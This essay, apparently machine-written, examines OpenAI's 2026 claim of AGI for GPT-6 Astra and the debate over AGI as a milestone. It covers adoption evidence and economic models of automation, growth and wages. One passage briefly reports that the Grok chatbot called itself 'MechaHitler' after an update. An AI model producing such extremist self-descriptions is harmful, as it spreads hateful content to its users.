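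The 99.9% therefore describes the combination of model and software. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness alone, because similar software had raised the older model's score only to 38.3%. The Standard score is the fairer comparison between models, while the adapter score may be a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. Kapoor and Narayanan count a chess program that a model downloads as part of what the system can do. By that standard the higher score is legitimate, but it also shows that anyone who defines AGI by a system's properties must first decide where the system ends.

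OpenAI emphasised the higher figure, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the benchmark as saturated, with no room left for improvement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) records that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

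Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, pointed out that Brockman was making a historical claim, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. His claim has almost the form that Kapoor and Narayanan had said a meaningful claim must take, except that he was predicting what people would conclude in hindsight.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, was more cautious. He called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and reported that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but he wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and its closed puzzles cover only a small part of that. So although its results in April were good evidence that AGI had not arrived, a near-perfect score in September could not show that it had.

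In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, considered the model a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had named a definition or test when they said that AGI was here. Huang had also announced its arrival in March, less than six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

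OpenAI's figures also drew criticism. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports, citing Fortune, that an advance copy of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. These match the adapter scores that ARC Prize recorded at two effort settings. Stanford doctoral researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI of repeatedly running tests with small changes to get the best result.

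The verdict on Astra depends on which definition a person picks:

| What the definition requires | Family | Astra's record in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI, 2018) | Impact | Not shown |
| Self-understanding and self-control (Goertzel) | Internal workings | No accepted way to measure it |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Behaviour | Near-perfect in closed puzzles with the adapter; other skills open |
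| At least eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher) | Behaviour | No known success on any of the ten at launch |

OpenAI did not publish a result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October. GDPval is the company's best test of whether a model meets its definition of AGI, so the published results left that definition untested.

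### What followed the announcement

Forrester's advice to its clients relied on the new label, but the larger decisions of that autumn had other causes. OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. At the United Nations that month, President Trump used the term "super intelligence", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly spoke to the Security Council about keeping people in control. No government seems to have changed a rule because Brockman welcomed the AGI era.

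At the end of November, three months after announcing an AGI era, OpenAI published an essay arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, rather than on the term AGI. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

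Businesses still needed help putting AI to work. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that on 1 December, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI announced that their engineers would join customers' teams to bring AI into production. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a capable model is only the first step, though software companies also sell this kind of help for ordinary products.

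The episode supports the claim that a declaration of AGI is not a reason to act. It is weaker evidence about whether capability is a reason to act, because some of the abilities that impressed Brockman may also have contributed to the safety concerns. OpenAI could still have to respond to what its models did even if it ignored the label.

### Three objections

Day and night are clearly different even though no particular minute separates them, and the same could be true of the periods before and after AGI. Altman said in 2024 that AGI was not a moment in time and that people would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, of its arrival. They could still agree a decade later that it had arrived.

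Kapoor and Narayanan could accept this. In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, they concede that the early arrival of strong AGI would not be normal. They would probably answer that the twilight could last for years, and that businesses and governments have to plan during it. Sun makes a similar point in jasmi.news by comparing AGI to climate change. She thinks that talk of a single tipping point encourages people to ask whether they have reached it, while the damage grows unevenly before and after any threshold. The objection weakens the claim that AGI would be unobservable, but nobody could identify it on the day it arrived, which is enough to undermine a company's announcement.

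People can also define AGI precisely enough for a single purpose. For a bet, Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. An insurer or a regulator could do the same with tasks that matter to it, without settling what intelligence is.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that developers will train their systems to meet whatever test people write down. A secret or frequently changing test would reduce this problem but not remove it, and ARC Prize has had to keep producing harder benchmarks. Kapoor and Narayanan might add that a definition made for one purpose will mislead people who use it for another. Mitchell makes a similar point about law, where the choice of definition could change how a policy applies. But Kapoor and Narayanan can't reject narrow thresholds altogether, since they plan to track such thresholds themselves. The objection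 shows that people can define something useful in advance, but it does little to weaken the case against one all-purpose threshold.

The most practical objection is that AI's effects may arrive before it meets any definition of AGI, if it becomes superhuman at some tasks while still failing at others. In that case, people who wait for the label would prepare too late. Bauschard, who writes about education, judged that Astra was not yet AGI but that such a system could still make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete.

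Kapoor and Narayanan also observe that AI's abilities are uneven, and they use this to argue against the label AGI. They expect useful automation to reach different sectors at very different times, and each sector to adapt slowly. No definition of AGI can settle whether sectors will adapt slowly, because that is a question about adoption. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that AI had progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and long, open-ended tasks was growing. If they are right, software and mathematics may change well before any system is good enough at everything else to be called AGI.

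## How capability reaches the economy, and who adopts first

Kapoor and Narayanan's economic claim depends on how long an advance in AI takes to change the way people work. They adapted their account from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a long-standing body of research on how new technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages, making four in all.

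| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without AI | The gap between capability and reliability; the need to learn from use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
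| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on how fast methods improve matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they intend to hold however fast methods improve. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

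Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes can cause harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how much driving could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in ordinary organisations, where much of what people know is unwritten and privacy concerns discourage companies from sharing data. Developers may therefore have to repeat the process in each sector, or even in each organisation.

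This assumes, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out, that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. An AI that became extremely good at coding might instead acquire general skills that carried over to other fields with little feedback. In a related objection, Scott Alexander notes in the AI Futures Project reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He thinks the two decades reflect how much data current systems need, and he sees no reason why future systems should need as much. That is a good objection to a fixed speed limit on products, but it has less force at the later stages, where people and organisations have to do the learning.

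Early adopters have to find out what a product is good for and when to distrust it. This takes longest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They also describe a tool from Epic, a health-records company, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late for the prediction to be useful.

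Adaptation often requires people to act together, and it is the least predictable stage. American air traffic controllers still work with technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor have found that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow steps stay slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides of a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, the case gets longer and neither side is better off.

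### Electric factories

Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who wrote that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts, so owners had to put the machines where the shafts could reach them. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. They also had to reorganise the work, hire differently and train workers who now had more autonomy. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, and each industry had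 to experiment.

Part of the forty years that electrification took went into building power stations and laying cables, and owners had reason to keep old buildings until they wore out. AI reaches offices over their existing internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that not having to build such infrastructure has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Electrification is therefore better evidence that reorganising work is slow than that AI will take forty years to spread.

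### Why deployment is not diffusion

A company deploys a capability by putting it into a product, and can now do this for hundreds of millions of people at once. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people often mistake deployment for diffusion, which also depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day.

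That example also supports the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need one, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. This product change increased use more in weeks than a year of availability had. Developers can quickly remove some barriers to adoption by changing a product's design.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart that compares ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months, with services such as Instagram and Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work around a new tool. They note that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users a year later. That slowdown did not last, and Sam Altman reported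 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But someone who asks one question a week counts the same in that total as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI adoption feels dramatically faster than earlier waves of technology, even though most people, most of the time, decide against using a new capability. They think it feels faster because a new capability now reaches everybody on the same day, and people have to decide at once whether to use it. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet at home often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and many learned to use it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime.

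### What American workers report

The best-known adoption figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used the survey to ask about generative AI, and found that 40% of adults in this age group used the technology. Most used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The ratio of these two ranges implies that workers produce about 25% more in an hour when they use AI.

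Use has grown since then. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported that 45% of adults used generative AI by late 2024. They found that 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, they reported that the share of adults had risen to 54.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor used the August 2024 figures to question whether AI was spreading faster than the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers reached 20% in three. But computers were expensive, and they suspect that early owners used them for more hours than people used generative AI. If so, AI may have spread more slowly by that measure. This is hard to test without figures for the hours people spent on early computers.

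The survey's estimates of time saved are more informative than its counts of users. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates that generative AI saved 1.62% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16% a year later. The later figure is about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. If workers turned all the saved time into output, the year's increase would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth, which is noticeable but far from an economic shock. However, the estimates depend on workers' own reports, as the writer Dror Poleg warns, and workers may not spend the time they save on more work.

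The same series can support a slow forecast or a fast one. The time saved will reach 10% of work hours in about 14 years if it keeps growing by 0.54 percentage points a year, or in just over five if it keeps growing by a third each year. The series is too short to tell which is right, and the time saved fell slightly in the third quarter of 2025.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked the survey answers to occupations and tasks in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and summarised the result in a St. Louis Fed column as widespread but shallow adoption. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations and on less than 3% of job tasks. This pattern would be expected if individuals had taken up AI before their employers reorganised around it. It would look much the same if AI were not yet good enough at most tasks, so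 the survey cannot show which barrier is limiting use.

### What firms report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In December 2025 the economist Timothy Taylor, in *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools?* (Conversable Economist), found the adoption rate lower than the talk about AI would suggest. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Census figure is a reasonable guide to how many firms have started using AI but a poor guide to how much they have changed, because it gives a small shop the same weight as a bank and counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole company depends on AI.

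*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise. This fits the idea of a long gap between adopting a technology and benefiting from it. But that share would not reflect any larger gains at companies that were already benefiting, and managers may not be able to separate the effect of AI from other influences on profit.

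For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations likely to be affected by chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, rather than relying on workers' and managers' impressions of the results. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. This is strong evidence that widespread use of chatbots need not change pay quickly. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could carry out long tasks, and many Danish workers are paid under collective agreements that respond slowly to any new technology.

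### Software as the test case

Programmers are among the people most likely to adopt AI quickly, because they understand the tools and can often check the results by running the code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and used it on more than 30 million changes that about 160,000 developers made to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States. Agents, which can write a whole set of changes from a short description, came into wide use only in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined the traces they left in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted agents by February 2026.

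Those figures are some of the best evidence against slow diffusion, because they show a product reaching a large part of a profession in about a year. The effect on finished software was smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their use of AI to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose with each generation of tools. The total increase was 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents. But these developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches.

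Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either can do the other's work. In a simplified calculation, if AI and people contribute equally to a release at the start, and people's work stays fixed while AI's contribution rises by 180%, output rises by about 24%. If AI's contribution rose without limit, output would still rise by only 26%, because people would still have to do their part. The calculation assumes that people's part of the job does not shrink, but a better agent might take over some of it.

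The same study found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Developers can write more software than users have time for, and no coding tool can remove the limit set by users' time. However, the study cannot show whether the new apps are better than the old ones, or how much software companies now write for their own use.

Programmers' dependence on AI may also have made its effect on their productivity harder to measure. In February 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an experiment measuring how much AI speeds up experienced developers. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that its data were unreliable and probably understated the gain, since the people who benefit most were likely to be missing. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50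 an hour and had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once. METR still thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier.

### Revenue and willingness to pay

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any measure of productivity. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. Alexander treats willingness to pay as perhaps the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. It has an advantage over surveys, since people who pay for something usually expect to benefit from it.

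But revenue does not directly measure diffusion. A company may pay for a trial that it later abandons, and some customers are start-ups spending investors' money. The growth also began from almost nothing. Even if all of OpenAI's $40 billion came from American customers, it would equal a little over 0.1% of an economy of about $30 trillion. A company's revenue can double every year for several years while most work goes on as before, though if it kept doubling for much longer, it would have to show up in the national statistics.

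### The boldest adopters

Alexander's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, which adopt new software only after long meetings, official approval and training. He thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. His example is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after an update. The company took it down briefly, and people went on using it to answer factual questions once it returned.

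Alexander also argues that individuals no longer need their institutions' approval to use AI. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. As a doctor, he says this matches what he sees among colleagues, many of whom type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have overlooked anything. He cites another study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. None of this required a hospital or law firm to buy a specialised system, and some of it broke company rules.

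Alexander attributes this to the technology itself. Only specialists could install and interpret the statistical tools of the 2010s. A chatbot is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. If that is right, better systems should be easier to adopt, because an employer would have less to rearrange around them. Kapoor and Narayanan deny this for AI agents in the AI Snake Oil essay, saying that companies will still have to evaluate such systems carefully and integrate them into existing work.

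Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the claim about doctors by looking at how doctors use AI. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a serious but sensible use, since even an unreliable system can catch errors. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

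The two figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are too far apart to describe the same behaviour in the same population, so at least one depends heavily on its sample or wording. The AMA figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of change, at least between 2023 and 2024. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede something to Alexander in their answer. If a doctor changes a treatment because a chatbot spotted a problem, AI has affected a patient without any change to the hospital, so the impact came before the adaptation stage.

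Alexander also objects to counting hours because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it transformed shopping. He suspects that a White House official may have used a chatbot to work out the American tariffs of April 2025, which would have taken a single session. The evidence is circumstantial, since the rates resembled those that several chatbots recommended, and the government denied it. Still, the example illustrates why work hours are a poor measure of influence over important decisions, though they remain a sensible measure of economic output.

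The boldest adopters set the pace for a whole economy only if customers and workers move to them or slower companies copy them. Suppose companies that produce a tenth of a country's output double their productivity and the others stay as they are. Total output rises by about 10%, or by less if the rest of the economy cannot supply what the fast companies need. Spreading the gains further might take a few years in software. In healthcare or construction, licences and local markets protect slow organisations from competition. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth is most convincing in sectors like these.

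Alexander's scenario, however, depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by the whole economy. AI companies face few regulations and know the technology better than anyone, so they can use a new model in their own research almost at once. Alexander mentions a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts show that the department intends to use AI, but not how armed forces work with it. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, so they have no answer on one of his three groups.

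### Whether the first country gains a lasting lead

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to competition between states, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy, whoever invented them. One of his main cases in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the period around 1900. Germany led in chemicals, a prestigious new industry, while the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who spread new machine tools through many industries. On this view, a country that built AGI first would gain little if its companies were slow to use it.

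Recent evidence from Europe supports Ding. European companies can buy much the same AI models as American ones, yet *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in adoption between Europe and the United States, and between European countries. Differences in workers and types of firm account for a sizeable part of these gaps. Adoption is also closely related to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

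An advantage in diffusion may not last either. Daniotti and colleagues found that the American lead in AI-written code was shrinking. So Kapoor and Narayanan's case gives more reason not to rely on invention than to expect the United States to stay ahead by adopting faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan still expect other countries to copy new models quickly. In May 2026 they wrote that adversaries, especially states, could match the most advanced capabilities "within months". If so, the first country to build AGI would have a monopoly only briefly.

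The main reply is that a few months could be decisive if progress compounds. Suppose one country stays six months ahead of another, and some measure of AI's capability, such as the amount of research work it can do, doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every year, the leader has about 1.4 times as much capability as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the leader has about 2.8 times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. The same lead in months is therefore a much larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the leader also used its AI to speed up its own research, the lead in months could grow.

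Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that even 64 times as much capability is worth little until people put it to use. That is a good answer about productivity but a weaker one about military or intelligence operations, where a few specialised organisations might be able to use a new system without reorganising an economy. Ding's cases concern national productivity over decades, so they cannot settle whether a short lead in such operations could be decisive. The argument that nobody gains from being first is well supported for long-run economic power but much less so for sudden military advantage. Such an advantage depends on whether AI research can accelerate as sharply as the reply assumes.

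### What would count against slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis does not depend on the speed of technical progress, so evidence against it would have to come from the later stages, in how people and organisations use AI. They also decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because they think it depends on political choices. Without such forecasts, their prediction that AI will take decades to spread is hard to refute early, since a technology that needs thirty years to spread may grow very fast in its first five.

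Some observations would still count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The time that American workers save with AI could keep growing by a third each year and approach 10% of work hours around 2031. Software releases and the use of new software could start to rise as fast as coding activity, which would mean that people were no longer the bottleneck in the best-documented industry. Large companies could report profits from redesigned work within a year or two of adopting agents, whereas factory owners needed decades. Hospitals, insurers or courts could let AI make consequential decisions on its own, despite the liability rules that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold them back.

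In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose different warning signs. They would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI independently completed software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. These signs measure capability and use inside AI companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both and still expect slow effects elsewhere. For workforce changes, Sarma and colleagues recommend responding to observed effects such as displaced workers and shifts in productivity, which is closer to what the normal technology view implies.

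Researchers could combine the two approaches by measuring the delay between capability and adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their claims about non-technical barriers will face a much harder test once agents cross the capability thresholds they plan to track. For each field, researchers could record when an agent first did a kind of work reliably and how long most organisations in that field then took to reorganise around it. A delay of ten years or more in field after field would vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor. If the delay were only one or two years, and shorter in each new field than in the last, their economic case against treating AGI as a milestone would lose its main support.

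## What happens as automation nears completeness

Much of the delay between a new capability and its economic effects comes from the work people still do around the machine: preparing its inputs, checking its results and handling whatever it cannot do. The delay might shrink sharply if a system could do a whole job without that work. The last tasks that machines take over may therefore matter far more than the earlier ones, which is probably the best economic argument for treating general capability as a milestone.

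### Tasks, jobs and the last human step

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A translator, for example, reads the source text, drafts a translation, checks technical terms and discusses the result with a client. Software might take over only the drafting. Narayanan used this model in his World Bank talk, which drew on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He contrasted the loss of tasks to machines with reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people.

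Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and machines take over a share *f* of the work, which they do *s* times as fast as people. People still need 100 × (1−*f*) hours for the rest, and the machines need 100 × *f*/*s*. The whole job therefore gets faster by a factor of

1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*s*)

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that they can share. With machines that work 100 times as fast as people, it gives these results:

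| Share of the work that machines do | Hours for the whole job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 |

The upper rows support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. When machines do half the work, the job gets about twice as fast, even if the machines are infinitely fast. Their opponents can point to the lower rows, where automating the last 10% of the work produces most of the speed-up. Modest effects so far are therefore weak evidence that later effects will be modest. The curve has no jumps, but it becomes very steep near the end.

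However, each percentage point of the work that machines take over saves the same 0.99 hours in the table. If clients want the same number of jobs as before, the demand for human hours falls steadily, with no late surge. Output surges only if clients want many more jobs done, and they may not, as the developers who wrote more apps without gaining more total usage found.

The formula also assumes that people's remaining tasks take as long as they did before. But workers may drop a slow step that nobody needs or gain a new one, such as checking the machine's work. If a machine does 99% of a job but checking its work takes a tenth of the original time, the job gets about 9 times faster, not 100. The value of full automation therefore depends on whether anyone still has to check the result.

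### Growth and wages in economic models

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the task model to a whole economy. They assumed tasks are poor substitutes, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth depends increasingly on the tasks that remain hard to improve. Farming is the usual example, because its output rose enormously while its share of the economy shrank.

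In this model, growth can stay ordinary even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces long-run growth of about 2% a year, a typical rate for rich countries.

Complete automation changes this, because output then depends only on the stock of machines, and machines can make more machines. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and produces output each year worth a third of its capital. Its capital grows by 1.7% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 8.3%, and it keeps rising as technology improves. If some tasks still needed people, a shortage of workers would pull the return on extra machines back down. Growth need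 not jump on the day machines take over the last task, but a shortage of workers no longer keeps it steady. Complete automation is therefore a feedback threshold, like the point at which an infection starts to spread.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask what happens to wages on the way to AGI. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on whether automation, which leaves workers with fewer tasks, outpaces investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Suppose, for example, that a country's machines could do nine times as much work as its people, and that the elasticity of substitution is again 0.5.

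| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Wages more than quadruple while workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. They then collapse before automation is complete, because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once 90% of tasks are automated, people start competing with machines on work that both can do, and a worker earns only what a machine would cost for the same work. With 99 times as much machine capacity as human capacity, wages at 90% automation would still be about 30 times their starting level, and they would fall back to the starting level only at 99%.

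Korinek and Suh also describe a case with no threshold, in which the tasks people can do have no upper limit of complexity. If enough of those tasks are very complex, machines never become able to do them all, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. An input in fixed supply, such as land, can make the fall worse. So whether full automation is a milestone for workers depends partly on whether human abilities have such a limit, which is unsettled, and partly on how fast companies build machines.

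In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use American data to estimate how long the early, flat part of the curve might last. They expect automation to speed up growth for decades, but very slowly. In their main forecast, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They attribute the slow pace to weak links, which are tasks that still depend on slowly improving human labour after most others have been automated. The forecast is based on past automation, so its assumptions would fail if a system learned new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

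Companies can make sudden choices even when technology improves smoothly. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which one bad step spoils the whole product, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified version, a worker does two tasks, and the product's value is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. She reaches a quality of 1 on a task that has her full attention. If she divides her time between both, she reaches 0.5 on each, and the product is worth 0.25. The company pays her 0.1, and a machine costs nothing.

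Once a machine can do one of the worker's two tasks at a quality above 0.25, the company gives it that task and she concentrates on the other. Her work becomes more valuable as the machine improves, because the machine's quality multiplies hers. When the machine's quality reaches about 0.89, using it for both tasks becomes more profitable than paying her. The company then goes from one full-time worker to none, although the machine has improved only slightly and profit does not jump. Product quality falls from about 0.89 to 0.79. Someone counting how many of her tasks a machine could do would have seen long in advance that her job was at risk, but could not have told from the count when she would lose it.

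### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a sudden economic effect in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to develop from a chatbot into a drop-in remote worker, a system that could take over a remote job much as a new employee would. He thought this required three improvements, which developers could make by about 2027. The system would have to learn about a company from its documents and messages, work on a problem for days instead of minutes, and use a computer as a person does.

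Aschenbrenner accepted that earlier systems would spread slowly, because companies would have to do tedious work to fit them into their operations. He expected the drop-in worker to arrive before many companies had finished that work and to make it unnecessary, so the economic value of AI could rise somewhat discontinuously. His argument answers Narayanan and Kapoor by explaining both why effects have been small and why the delay might end. Factory owners had to rearrange their machines because electric motors worked best in a different layout, but a system that reads the same email and edits the same files as the staff would fit into a company's existing operations.

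Kapoor and Narayanan still answer that companies would have to evaluate and integrate such a worker. Companies evaluate people too, through interviews, references and trial periods, but they have long experience of how people go wrong. An AI system can do the difficult part of a job well and fail at a part that any employee would manage. But unlike a human recruit, the same AI system can work for thousands of companies, so what one learns about its weaknesses can help the others. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that introducing such a worker would take time, but a trial period takes months, and their argument depends on the process taking decades.

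The AI Snake Oil essay also describes people as a "moving target". As machines make some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so a system that outperforms people at most of today's work may not outperform them at most of the work they do later. This has been true of earlier automation, but it remains true only while people can find enough new tasks that machines do worse. Korinek and Suh's hopeful case depends on the same condition. A system that could learn a new task as quickly as a person would remove the advantage of moving to new tasks.

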